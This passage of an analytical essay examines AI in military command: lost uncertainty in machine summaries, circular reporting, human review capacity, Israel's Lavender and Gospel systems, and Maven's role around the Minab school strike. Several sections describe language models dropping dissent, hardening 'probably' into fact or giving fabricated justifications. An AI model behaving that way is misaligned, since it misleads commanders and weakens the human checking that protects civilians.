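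Peter Layton, in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that this preference for countable things can affect how an army fights. His main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. Junior fighters were the easiest to find quickly, and they came to dominate the lists ahead of more important Hamas commanders. Layton suggests that this helped push the army towards a slow war of attrition, but the evidence for that effect is thin. An army's own commanders decide whether junior fighters are worth attacking, so the lists may reflect their policy as much as the software. Layton also suggests that Ukraine's Delta system may have contributed to the shift to static warfare in 2023, though he concedes that nobody can prove it. A narrower version of his argument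 is more convincing. If a list puts the easily found targets first, a staff that works from the top will spend its time on them, whatever their value.

Finally, a language model drafts the morning summary, which includes the sentence "The enemy reserve has moved to the southern crossing." An analyst had commented during the night that the vehicles looked more like guns, but hers was one comment among many and the model left it out. A model can also turn "probably" into a plain statement, and the next model to summarise the page has no way to restore the word. This risk grows when agents report to other agents. In two of the scenarios that Richard and colleagues use to examine testing, one linking levels of command and one linking allies, agents exchange summaries in ordinary language instead of structured data. A structured message can have a compulsory field for confidence or for the name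 of whoever disagrees, but in an ordinary paragraph a doubt is passed on only if each agent repeats it.

Human staffs lose the same information at the same steps, but a commander can recover some of it by asking questions. A captain who wrote "tanks" after an hour with the images remembers hesitating, and a commander who knows the captain can hear that in the answer. When software made most of the choices, the briefing officer may never have had that doubt. Asking the language model to explain its sentence may produce only a fabricated justification, a problem CSET warned about.

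Annett and Giordano (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, arguing that human judgment in AI-enabled command interacts with "algorithmic prioritizations rather than unfiltered situational data", which shifts control over decisions. Their essay is an opinion piece with no measurements, and it overstates the contrast, because no commander of a large force has ever worked from unfiltered data. Pfaff (2026) is more hopeful. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, AI frees commanders and staffs from assembling information so they can spend more time interpreting it and judging uncertainty. That would be a real gain, but it depends on the uncertainty reaching them. If the second label disappeared at the first screen, nobody at the briefing can weigh the chance that the tanks are guns.

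### Three reports or one?

Losing track of a claim's source does the most measurable harm when the claim is repeated. Suppose the commander hears about the tanks from the intelligence section's summary, then from a slide sent by the corps, then from an AI assistant that answers a question about threats to the southern crossing. Three reports sound much more convincing than one, even if they all trace back to the same source.

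Bayes' rule shows how much independent reports should raise a commander's confidence. Suppose the commander initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the reserve was in the south. Suppose also that each report placing it there has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning the staff would be four times as likely to receive the report if the reserve were there as if it were not. To update the estimate, the commander converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies them by 4 for each independent report.

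A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. Each independent report multiplies the odds by four, so the first raises the chance to 50 per cent (1 to 1), the second to 80 per cent (4 to 1) and the third to about 94 per cent (16 to 1).

Now suppose that all three come from the same drone image. Once the first report existed, the corps slide and the assistant's answer would have repeated it whether or not there were any tanks. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so they don't change the odds that the tanks are there.

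| Reports heard | Chance if each has its own source | Chance if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 80% | 50% |
| Three | 94% | 50% |

A commander who mistakes the second situation for the first will feel almost certain of where the reserve is when the chance of being right is only about even. Over a hundred such decisions, the commander would expect to be wrong about six times but would be wrong about fifty times. If the plan is to switch the whole attack to the northern crossing whenever the commander puts the chance above 80 per cent, the division will often move its main effort for nothing.

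Many real cases fall in between. Perhaps a second drone filmed the vehicles from another angle, but the same recognition model labelled both films, and that model tends to mistake guns under nets for tanks. The second report then still raises the odds, but by less than a factor of 4. If it multiplies them by 1.5, the chance rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The staff can't make even this rough estimate without knowing which films and which model the reports came from.

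Circular reporting, in which copies of one report are mistaken for independent confirmation, is much older than computers, but language models could make it worse. When people copy a report, they often keep its phrases, so an alert reader can notice the same odd expression twice. A language model can reword the report every time, making three copies look like accounts from three observers. Summaries also take almost no effort to produce, and staff save them in databases that other AI assistants search.

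AI could also count the separate sources behind a set of reports. If every claim carried an identifier for the image or intercept it came from, a program could show the commander in a moment that three reports had one source, which an officer might need an evening of telephone calls to establish. The identifiers would also prevent the opposite mistake. A staff that has previously mistaken repetition for confirmation may dismiss three independent reports as repetition, and so keep its confidence at 50 per cent when it should be 94 per cent.

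### When output steers collection

An AI agent that picks its own sources adds a difficulty, because its early conclusions affect what it looks for next. In Richard and colleagues' scenario, for example, an agent keeps the shared picture for a group of warships. It queries the radars, aircraft, submarines and allied networks that it assesses will best fill the gaps in that picture, but it uses the same picture to identify the gaps.

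Suppose the division has a similar agent. After the first drone image, it rates the southern crossing as the likely location of the reserve and queries the sensors nearby. They detect more vehicles, as sensors near a front line usually do, and the agent becomes more confident in its estimate. Meanwhile, a ground sensor in the north has recorded heavy tracked vehicles, but the agent never opens that feed because the data it has gives it no reason to look there.

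An evaluator then checks the agent's work and passes it, because the conclusion follows from the data the agent retrieved, the citations are accurate and the map agrees with the sources. But the evaluator used only evidence the agent had selected, and a proper check needs evidence from outside that selection. A second team could search all the feeds, or the division could send a patrol to a place the agent had not searched. Both take people and time, and in war the staff may not learn the reserve's true position until it attacks.

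A similar loop can form between targeting and surveillance. Suppose the enemy has equal numbers of rocket launchers north and south of the main road, and drones find about one launcher per ten hours of flight over either area. The division has 100 drone hours a day and happens to start with 60 in the north and 40 in the south. It finds and strikes six launchers in the north and four in the south. The planning software then divides the next day's hours in proportion to the targets found, which again gives 60 and 40. As long as launchers remain about equally easy to find in both areas, this process won't correct the initial imbalance, and the records will keep making it look as if the north has 50% more launchers than the south.

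If the software moves ten hours of drone time a day to whichever area produced more targets, the south gets no drones after four days. The staff will then find no more launchers there and may conclude that there are none.

In this simple case, staff can expose and correct the mistake by dividing targets found by hours spent looking, which gives one target per ten hours in both areas. They can also reserve some flights for places chosen at random, though a commander who is short of drones will resent sending them over fields that are probably empty. Human collection managers also tend to return to the places where they found something last time. A program at least keeps an exact log of the hours, but this helps only if someone uses it.

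NGA has deliberately built links of this kind. It uses AI-generated data in its satellite tasking, and it also turns analysts' observations into structured data and feeds them back to its AI systems, in what Baker called a "virtuous data cycle". Analysts can improve the model by correcting its wrong labels. But if they mostly open the images that the model picked out, they will correct its false alarms far more often than its misses. Neither Whitworth nor Baker gave figures that would show whether the agency's collection has become lopsided. The danger is a reasonable inference from how the loop works, but nobody has shown it happening at NGA.

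### Intelligence with "no human hands"

So far, a person has handled information at some point between the sensor and the commander, but the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has removed that step for some of its products. In June 2025, NGA director Frank Whitworth told a conference that the agency had adopted a standard template marked "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and that "no human hands" took part in producing or sending out the products that used it. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported that such products were already circulating at the highest levels of the US government.

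*The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reported in September 2025 that Maven would begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to combatant commanders by June 2026, with the help of large language models. This is hard to reconcile with Whitworth's earlier remarks, because he had used the same phrase for products that already existed. Most likely, the plan concerned a new type of product, in which a language model would write up what the image-recognition software had found.

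There is no good public evidence that this happened on time. In his March 2026 testimony, Markham described automated tools and millions of detections but did not mention wholly machine-generated intelligence. In May he said that the agency wanted AI to get information "in the hands of analysts" within minutes so that it could quickly reach decision makers (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*). Baker, speaking in the month of the deadline, also described an analyst who looks at the image and works out what it means. NGA's listed purchases for fiscal year 2027 included research to speed its "transformation to autonomous, predictive" intelligence, which suggests that the transformation was not complete.

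The work may still have started without an announcement. It may be classified, and responsibility for it may have moved, because the Pentagon's March 2026 memo on Maven also ordered the programme's transfer from NGA to the department's chief AI office. NGA appears to have been issuing some products without human involvement a year before the deadline, but the step planned for June 2026 remains unconfirmed. The agency has not said how many such products it issues, which subjects they cover or how often they are wrong.

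The agency's label is a sensible answer to part of the problem. According to Breaking Defense, the label contains a matrix that distinguishes between a machine analysing the image and a machine only sending out the result, and software fills it in automatically for each product. Whitworth said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know this so they could ask further questions. The agency would not release an image of the label or its full wording. As officials described it, the label shows how much of the work a machine did, which is different from how likely the result is to be right or which alternatives the software rejected.

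The label can also be lost before the information reaches a commander. It surrounds an NGA product, but the commander may see only one sentence that an AI assistant in another headquarters took from that product. Unless someone has designed the assistant to include the label, the sentence will look like any other piece of intelligence.

Whitworth said a human may need to double-check machine output on targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that he also thought predicted threats needed some corroboration before anyone briefed a combatant commander or the president. That is a sensible requirement, but as the tank example shows, corroboration only helps if the second source is independent of the first.

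### What staffs hide without any AI

Staffs lose and distort information even without AI, so it would be a mistake to compare these systems with a staff that passes everything on faithfully. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. They relied heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story turned out to be false. The public version of their estimate also left out many of the analysts' caveats, which made it sound more confident. On the USS Vincennes, too, the crew labeled the airliner a fighter.

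Staffs also have motives, which software lacks, to distort the information they pass on. A battalion commander may report that his vehicles are ready because he expects to repair them by Thursday, and the brigade may round the figure up again before it reaches the division. An operations officer who has argued for crossing a river at the southern site may give less space to a report that the bank there is soft. Offices withhold data because it is embarrassing or because controlling it makes them important.

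A shared platform can weaken these habits. Breaking Defense (2025) described how planners using the Maven Smart System can choose which datasets they see, from sources at different classification levels, or write their own tools to display them. A planner who doubts the division's readiness figure may be able to open the battalion's own entry instead of asking three levels of officers who each have a reason to give an optimistic answer. CSET adds that the Pentagon's chief AI office gained the authority in January 2026 to push through bureaucratic and cultural barriers to data, and that senior leaders' support for doing so has never been stronger.

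This is a substantial benefit, and for some headquarters it may outweigh everything lost along the chain, but it has limits. A battalion commander who knows that the general can read his maintenance records may start to make the records themselves look better. Planners who pick their own datasets can pick the ones that support their plan. The original evidence helps only if the platform links to it and somebody follows the link.

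In the division, this check might take a few minutes. A major who is uneasy about the tanks clicks on the symbol, opens the drone footage and finds four vehicles with long barrels and thin armour, along with the night analyst's comment that they look like guns. The old paper process would hardly have let her do this before the briefing. But she has checked only one of several hundred symbols on the map.

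## What happens to human checking when AI output outgrows the staff?

The major who opened the drone footage took a few minutes to find that the four "tanks" were probably guns. At five minutes each, checking 400 symbols would take her more than 33 hours, and the briefing is in the morning, so she will check a few and trust the rest. The next night the software can put 800 symbols on the map almost as easily, but the division will have the same officers to check them.

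### The arithmetic of review

Suppose twenty reviewers at a hypothetical headquarters each work a 12-hour shift checking proposed targets. Together they have 14,400 minutes, minus time for meals, meetings and phone calls.

| Proposals in a shift | Proposals per reviewer | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 144 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 14.4 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 2.9 |

Suppose also that 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong. If reviewers have more than two hours for each of 100 proposals and catch 90 per cent of the ten errors, one gets through. If they have 14 minutes for each of 1,000 proposals and catch only half of the 100 errors, 50 get through.

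Part of that rise from 1 to 50 comes from the longer list. Even if the reviewers still caught 90 per cent of the errors, 10 would pass. Weaker checking raises that to 50. A headquarters that tracks only percentages will overlook the effect of the longer list. As long as the catch rate holds, about 1 per cent of the approved targets are wrong whether the list has 100 entries or 1,000 (assuming reviewers never reject a good one). The staff can truthfully report that its standards haven't slipped even though it approves ten times as many wrong targets. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the share of wrong targets rises to about 5 per cent.

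The fall to 50 per cent is an assumption. Real catch rates depend on how hard the cases are and on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers have tried to measure this bias in experiments.

Dividing minutes by proposals also leaves out the work that the software saves. Reviewers may have spent 120 of the original 144 minutes finding images, copying coordinates and chasing other offices, and only 24 judging the target. If the software now assembles a complete file, the same reviewers can spend 24 minutes judging each of 600 proposals. They have more time than before to think about each target if there are fewer than 600 proposals, and less if there are more. With 5,000, they have under three minutes for each. The tool can therefore improve checking or weaken it, depending on how many proposals the commander asks for.

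### Twenty people and two thousand

CSET reports that AI let 20 people in one Army corps do work that had once taken 2,000. The figure comes from Probasco's policy brief *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), which describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole targeting cycle, first in simple simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts an early success on the corps's training grounds, when a rocket destroyed a tank. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

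Many regard the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco writes that the corps matched its performance with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

She doesn't define "performance" in this comparison, so it could mean minutes from detection to approval or targets handled in an hour. She also doesn't give error rates for either cell or the number of trials. Her team watched one development exercise and interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, many of whom had a stake in the system. The brief covers how the Army bought and built the software and deliberately leaves out operational details. The claim may well be right, but nobody outside the programme can check it.

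The two head counts may also cover different things. Twenty is the number of people in the corps's cell, whereas 2,000 seems to include everyone whose work supported the earlier cell. A similar count for the corps might add the people who labelled images to train the models and developers from at least 21 companies. The 2003 staff also faced a real enemy in a country full of civilians, while soldiers on a training range don't have to check whether civilians have moved near a target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*, American forces spent months before that war building dossiers on targets and identifying potential collateral damage.

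*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how West Point cadets respond to AI advice, cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but her hundredfold ratio compares numbers of people, not time. If 20 people do the work of 2,000 at the same pace, each target receives a hundredth of the human attention. That is a great gain if the lost attention went to retyping coordinates, but a loss if some of it went to checking whether the target had been identified correctly, and the comparison doesn't show which was the case.

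Army leaders hoped to go further, to 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as chosen. Twenty people have 1,200 minutes in an hour, so they could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time. (The brief doesn't say that the same 20 people would have to make them all.)

Maven made many errors for reviewers to catch. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then. The corps's soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm worse and worked with its developers to improve it, so people were still looking closely at the output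 at that stage.

### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

Before Israel's armed forces turned to AI, they had too few targets for their wars in Gaza. The air force ran out in 2014, and in 2019 the military founded a targets directorate with hundreds of officers and soldiers to keep that from happening again. One of its tools, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that seem to belong to the enemy. It recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on.

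Aviv Kohavi, who headed Israel's armed forces until early 2023, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the war of May 2021, he said, the directorate produced 100 a day, and Israel attacked about half of them. The Gospel supplied roughly 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war, so Kohavi's figure presumably covers the whole directorate's output, not just the Gospel's.

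After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the numbers rose much further. By early November the directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets. By mid-December the military reported that it had struck more than 22,000 and was striking up to 250 a day, but it didn't disclose how many had come from the Gospel. Software had also sped up the step after approval, which left the analyst's judgement as one of the few slow steps in the process. A program called Fire Factory calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and proposes a schedule, cutting hours of work to minutes.

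The military hadn't kept all the past analyst judgements that might have improved the Gospel. A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the system had data on targets but lacked data on what wasn't a target, because analysts had discarded the intelligence on things they had examined and rejected. A model can't learn from rejections it never receives, so reviewers may have to catch the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

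In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, which they also shared with the Guardian. The officers described a database that at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom AI had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the military checked a sample, found it about 90 per cent accurate and approved the list for wide use. Another program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracked listed men until they went home, where the air force could bomb them more easily, along with their families.

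One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, with dozens to do every day, and felt he had added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to +972, the check often amounted to confirming that the target was a man. Another officer defended the practice, arguing that in wartime nobody can assign scarce analysts to every junior militant, so one accepts the margin of error.

Checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours of work, which the twenty reviewers in the earlier example could finish in a single shift. At 14.4 minutes each, they would need 37 shifts. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, and a reviewer has little chance of spotting a wrong name in 20 seconds. These figures don't give a count of deaths, because not every man on the list became the target of a strike.

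The officers also described looser approval rules. In earlier wars, staff discussed whether a person was a legitimate target, and a legal adviser signed off. After 7 October, commanders demanded more targets and the process became much faster. +972 reported that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant, and many more for a senior commander. Each target's file included an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill. For evacuated areas, an algorithm estimated how many civilians remained and displayed the result as green, yellow or red.

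The Israeli military called some of these claims baseless and attributed others to a misunderstanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that every target meets the legal definition and the military's additional restrictions. Both accounts could be partly true, because an officer can complete a required review in 20 seconds. Records of how long the reviews took would help settle the matter, but Israel hasn't released them.

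Later reporting puts more of the blame on commanders. Relying on a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues conclude in a footnote that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

Suppose a program gives every man in a population a score and lists those who score above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, the list has 5,000 names, 250 of them wrong. With a cut-off of 0.6, it has 30,000 names, 6,000 of them wrong. The software and its accuracy on any one man are the same in both cases, so the person who chose the cut-off determined how many names were wrong.

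This argument is persuasive about responsibility, but review times still matter. The lower cut-off also gives the same analysts six times as many names, so each name gets a sixth of the time, and a larger share of the names is wrong. A commander who lowers the threshold therefore also weakens the human check, unless he or she finds more analysts.

### Iran: capacity, proposals and strikes

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his people get through vast quantities of data, and that humans made the final decisions on what to strike and when.

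Press accounts of the campaign give easily confused figures for Project Maven's capacity, the targets generated and the strikes carried out. In an interview summarised in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on the project, put Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Bloomberg investigation published as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), and made 13,000 strikes in 38 days,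 according to Pentagon data.

| What the number counts | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity before language models | About 1,000 targets a day | GZERO Media |
| Capacity with language models | 5,000 targets a day | GZERO Media |
| Targets generated and prioritised | About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Kane and Chaudhry |
| Targets struck | More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Los Angeles Times |
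| Strikes made | 13,000 in 38 days | Kane and Chaudhry |

The 13,000 strikes over 38 days averaged about 340 a day, and the number of targets may be lower because some took more than one weapon. The system could have processed 190,000 targets in that time at 5,000 a day. After the opening day, its capacity far exceeded the pace of the bombing.

The two figures of about 1,000 for the first day don't prove that American forces struck everything the software proposed. Some of the targets struck may have come from older plans, and people may have rejected some of the software's proposals. The number of proposals that reviewers rejected would be the most useful figure for judging human review, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. Nor has it disclosed how many people reviewed the list, or over how many days, so the division in the illustration can't be repeated for the real campaign. Officers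 can check a fixed site such as a barracks or a bridge months before a war, so a thousand strikes in a day don't necessarily require a thousand reviews that day.

Manson illustrates review at this speed with an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round to the system and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little indication of why the machine had flagged them. She judges more broadly that verification and cross-checking are quietly eroding, even though commanders formally make every final call. This is one man's experience, and the summary doesn't make clear whether he was at war or in an exercise. He may also have been right to accept the targets. As Richard and colleagues pointed out, acceptance rises both when a system improves and when its users stop looking.

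### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Reporters from Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Iranian officials had given a toll of at least 175.

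President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but the United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that United Nations investigators later found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. That finding doesn't settle who in the American chain of command is legally responsible.

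The error began long before anyone used Maven to plan the war. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had listed it as a military target. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced the school off from the base, painted it in bright colours and added playgrounds. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, where the school was still listed as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

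Targeting officials reportedly used a satellite image that was seven years old and didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018, which show a football pitch and painted walls. Perhaps the official image was too coarse or had the wrong date, or perhaps somebody mistook the school for part of the base.

People also had a later chance to catch the error. In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior officials had received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders had ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they didn't want to hold up the lists, according to Common Dreams. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's platform for developing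 targets.

In Bloomberg's September investigation, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had cut the time for finalising targets in the last days before the war. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff in earlier conflicts could spend hours preparing a proposed target list, including assessing whether each target fitted the aims of the operation. With Maven, they did much of this work in minutes. Some personnel at Central Command also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

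Few other people were available to do the checking. The Pentagon had set up teams to reduce civilian harm, and their work included confirming that a site was military and keeping no-strike lists up to date, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of this mission was gone. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

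It is unclear how the warnings CNN described fit with the staff's belief that Maven would warn them. The warnings may have come from different software, or may have reached senior officers but not the people who built the list. If they were general warnings that hundreds of files were out of date, they would have been easier to ignore than one about a school.

### Did AI contribute to the strike?

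Central Command declined to say in March whether AI had played any role in the strike on the Iranian school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials told the New York Times that AI was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more probable, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Six months later, officials involved in the full inquiry listed overreliance on AI among the causes. These statements are less contradictory than they look, because the officials in March seem to have been answering whether software had picked the wrong building, while the later ones described people who relied on the software for a check it wasn't doing.

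No public evidence establishes that an AI system chose the school, misread an image of it or ordered the attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point. The best-supported explanation is a false database entry that several people could have corrected but nobody did. The claim of overreliance on AI is plausible and comes from people with direct knowledge, but they spoke anonymously about a report that nobody outside the government has seen. Many newspapers have repeated the claim, but nearly all took it from Bloomberg, so their agreement adds no confirmation.

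Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed, according to Zee News. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. The function has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with it. If Palantir had to add this function, the staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence in February were probably relying on something it couldn't yet do, at least in that form. Testing Maven against its specification wouldn't have revealed their mistake, because they were wrong about what the specification included.

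The full report on the Iran school strike might settle some of this. Independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and through several layers, according to KEYT. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections, though it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

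*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a series of American strikes that includes a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 attack that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces made these terrible targeting errors without Maven. At Minab, too, a planner with a paper list could have copied the same false entry from the database.

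Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues from the same facts that AI can worsen existing failures, even when it produces no faulty intelligence, by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. On this view, it matters more whether a staff without Maven would have worked slowly enough to notice a mistake than whether Maven made one.

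Both arguments have merit, and they disagree mostly about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can test. Staff who spend hours on a target list have more chances to open a recent photograph than staff who spend minutes, but they may not take them. The Minab entry had been wrong for about a decade, including long periods when nobody was in a hurry. A reviewer with 2.9 minutes could have looked at a current image and seen a playground, but would hardly have had time to search a second, unconnected database for an analyst's note from 2019.

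A sensible staff would spend less of its checking time on isolated radar sites and more on buildings near homes. That would have helped little at Minab if the staff had sorted its list by the database's labels, because a school recorded as a Revolutionary Guards facility would have looked like a target that needed little checking.

### Where the saved time went

In the cases on record, commanders seem to have used the speed of AI proposals mostly for purposes other than giving officers more time for judgement. The 18th Airborne Corps reported its gain as a smaller staff. In Gaza, intelligence officers said the speed was used to meet a demand for more targets. Before the attack on Iran, work that had taken hours took minutes, but the administration wanted more than 1,000 targets hit in a day, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The civilian-harm teams that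 could have used the extra time for checking had lost most of their people. The evidence from both wars comes largely from anonymous insiders. For Iran, much of it concerns one strike that went wrong, while cases in which faster work gave a reviewer time to spare a building leave no such record.

So the software reduced the time for judgement only by making the larger demand possible. A staff that needs hours for each list can't deliver 1,000 checked targets at a few days' notice. Its commander must wait, accept fewer targets or knowingly strike unchecked ones. With a fast tool, nobody has to make that choice openly. But an impatient government might have demanded the same 1,000 targets from a slower staff and got them straight from the old database, with even less review.

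*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) argues that Western forces can't keep their present model of human oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should therefore redesign it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also doubted that human approval is enough. Palantir's new function suggests one possible design, in which software makes the proposals and also does the dull part of the checking. If such a program examined all 5,000 proposals in the earlier example and flagged 250 as doubtful, the twenty reviewers could spend their whole shift on those and have almost an hour for each instead of 2.9 minutes. They would not look at the other 4,750, so the reliability of the checking would depend on how many errors the program had missed.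 The commander would also have to hold back the 250 until the reviewers had finished, and according to CNN's sources, commanders before Minab had warnings of this kind and didn't wait.

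## Do officers trust AI advice too much or too little?

Even a reviewer who has an hour for each doubtful target must decide how much weight to give the software's recommendation. Automation bias leads reviewers to trust it too much, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that they should follow.

Suppose a supply officer in the division at the river is choosing a road for the bridging trucks, and her route-planning software recommends the southern track. That morning's photograph shows a crater in the track, but she sends the trucks that way because the software recommends it. Psychologists call this kind of automation bias an error of commission. She would make an error of omission if she never looked at the photograph because the software had raised no alert. If the software instead warned her that a culvert wouldn't bear the trucks, she would show algorithm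 aversion by sending them over it because of last week's false alarm, even though nine in ten of the software's warnings had proved right.

How far an officer should trust an AI program depends on how good its advice is compared with her own judgment. If she judges a hundred roads by herself, she might get 70 right. If the program gets 90 right, always following its advice would cut her mistakes from 30 to 10. If it gets only 60 right, always following it would raise them to 40.

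Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a real case of aversion, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner as civilian. The official inquiry doesn't quite support this. It found that Aegis provided accurate flight data, and its experts suspected that the crew had unconsciously misread the data, which is different from distrusting a computer.

### Cadets and the public

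The experiment that most directly measures both too much and too little trust in AI began with civilians. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an aircraft-recognition test to 9,000 adults in nine countries, and they published the results in 2024. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those who knew more did so less, much as beginners in many fields overrate themselves. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

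In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier respondents who were 25 or under and had some university education.

Each participant learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback came ten harder ones, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some of the features partly or wholly hidden. The participant gave an answer, and then an adviser offered its own. The researchers presented this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. Its advice was right or wrong at random. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. (In one of the nine conditions, no advice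 arrived.)

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The middle two rows are shares of all the easier rounds the researchers analysed, meaning those where a careful person could see the right answer. The last row covers only the rounds with wrong advice and comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

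On either measure, the cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including teaching about AI, may explain this, though they say they can't prove it. In their own model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow bad advice, so there is little support for the idea that teaching about AI made the difference.

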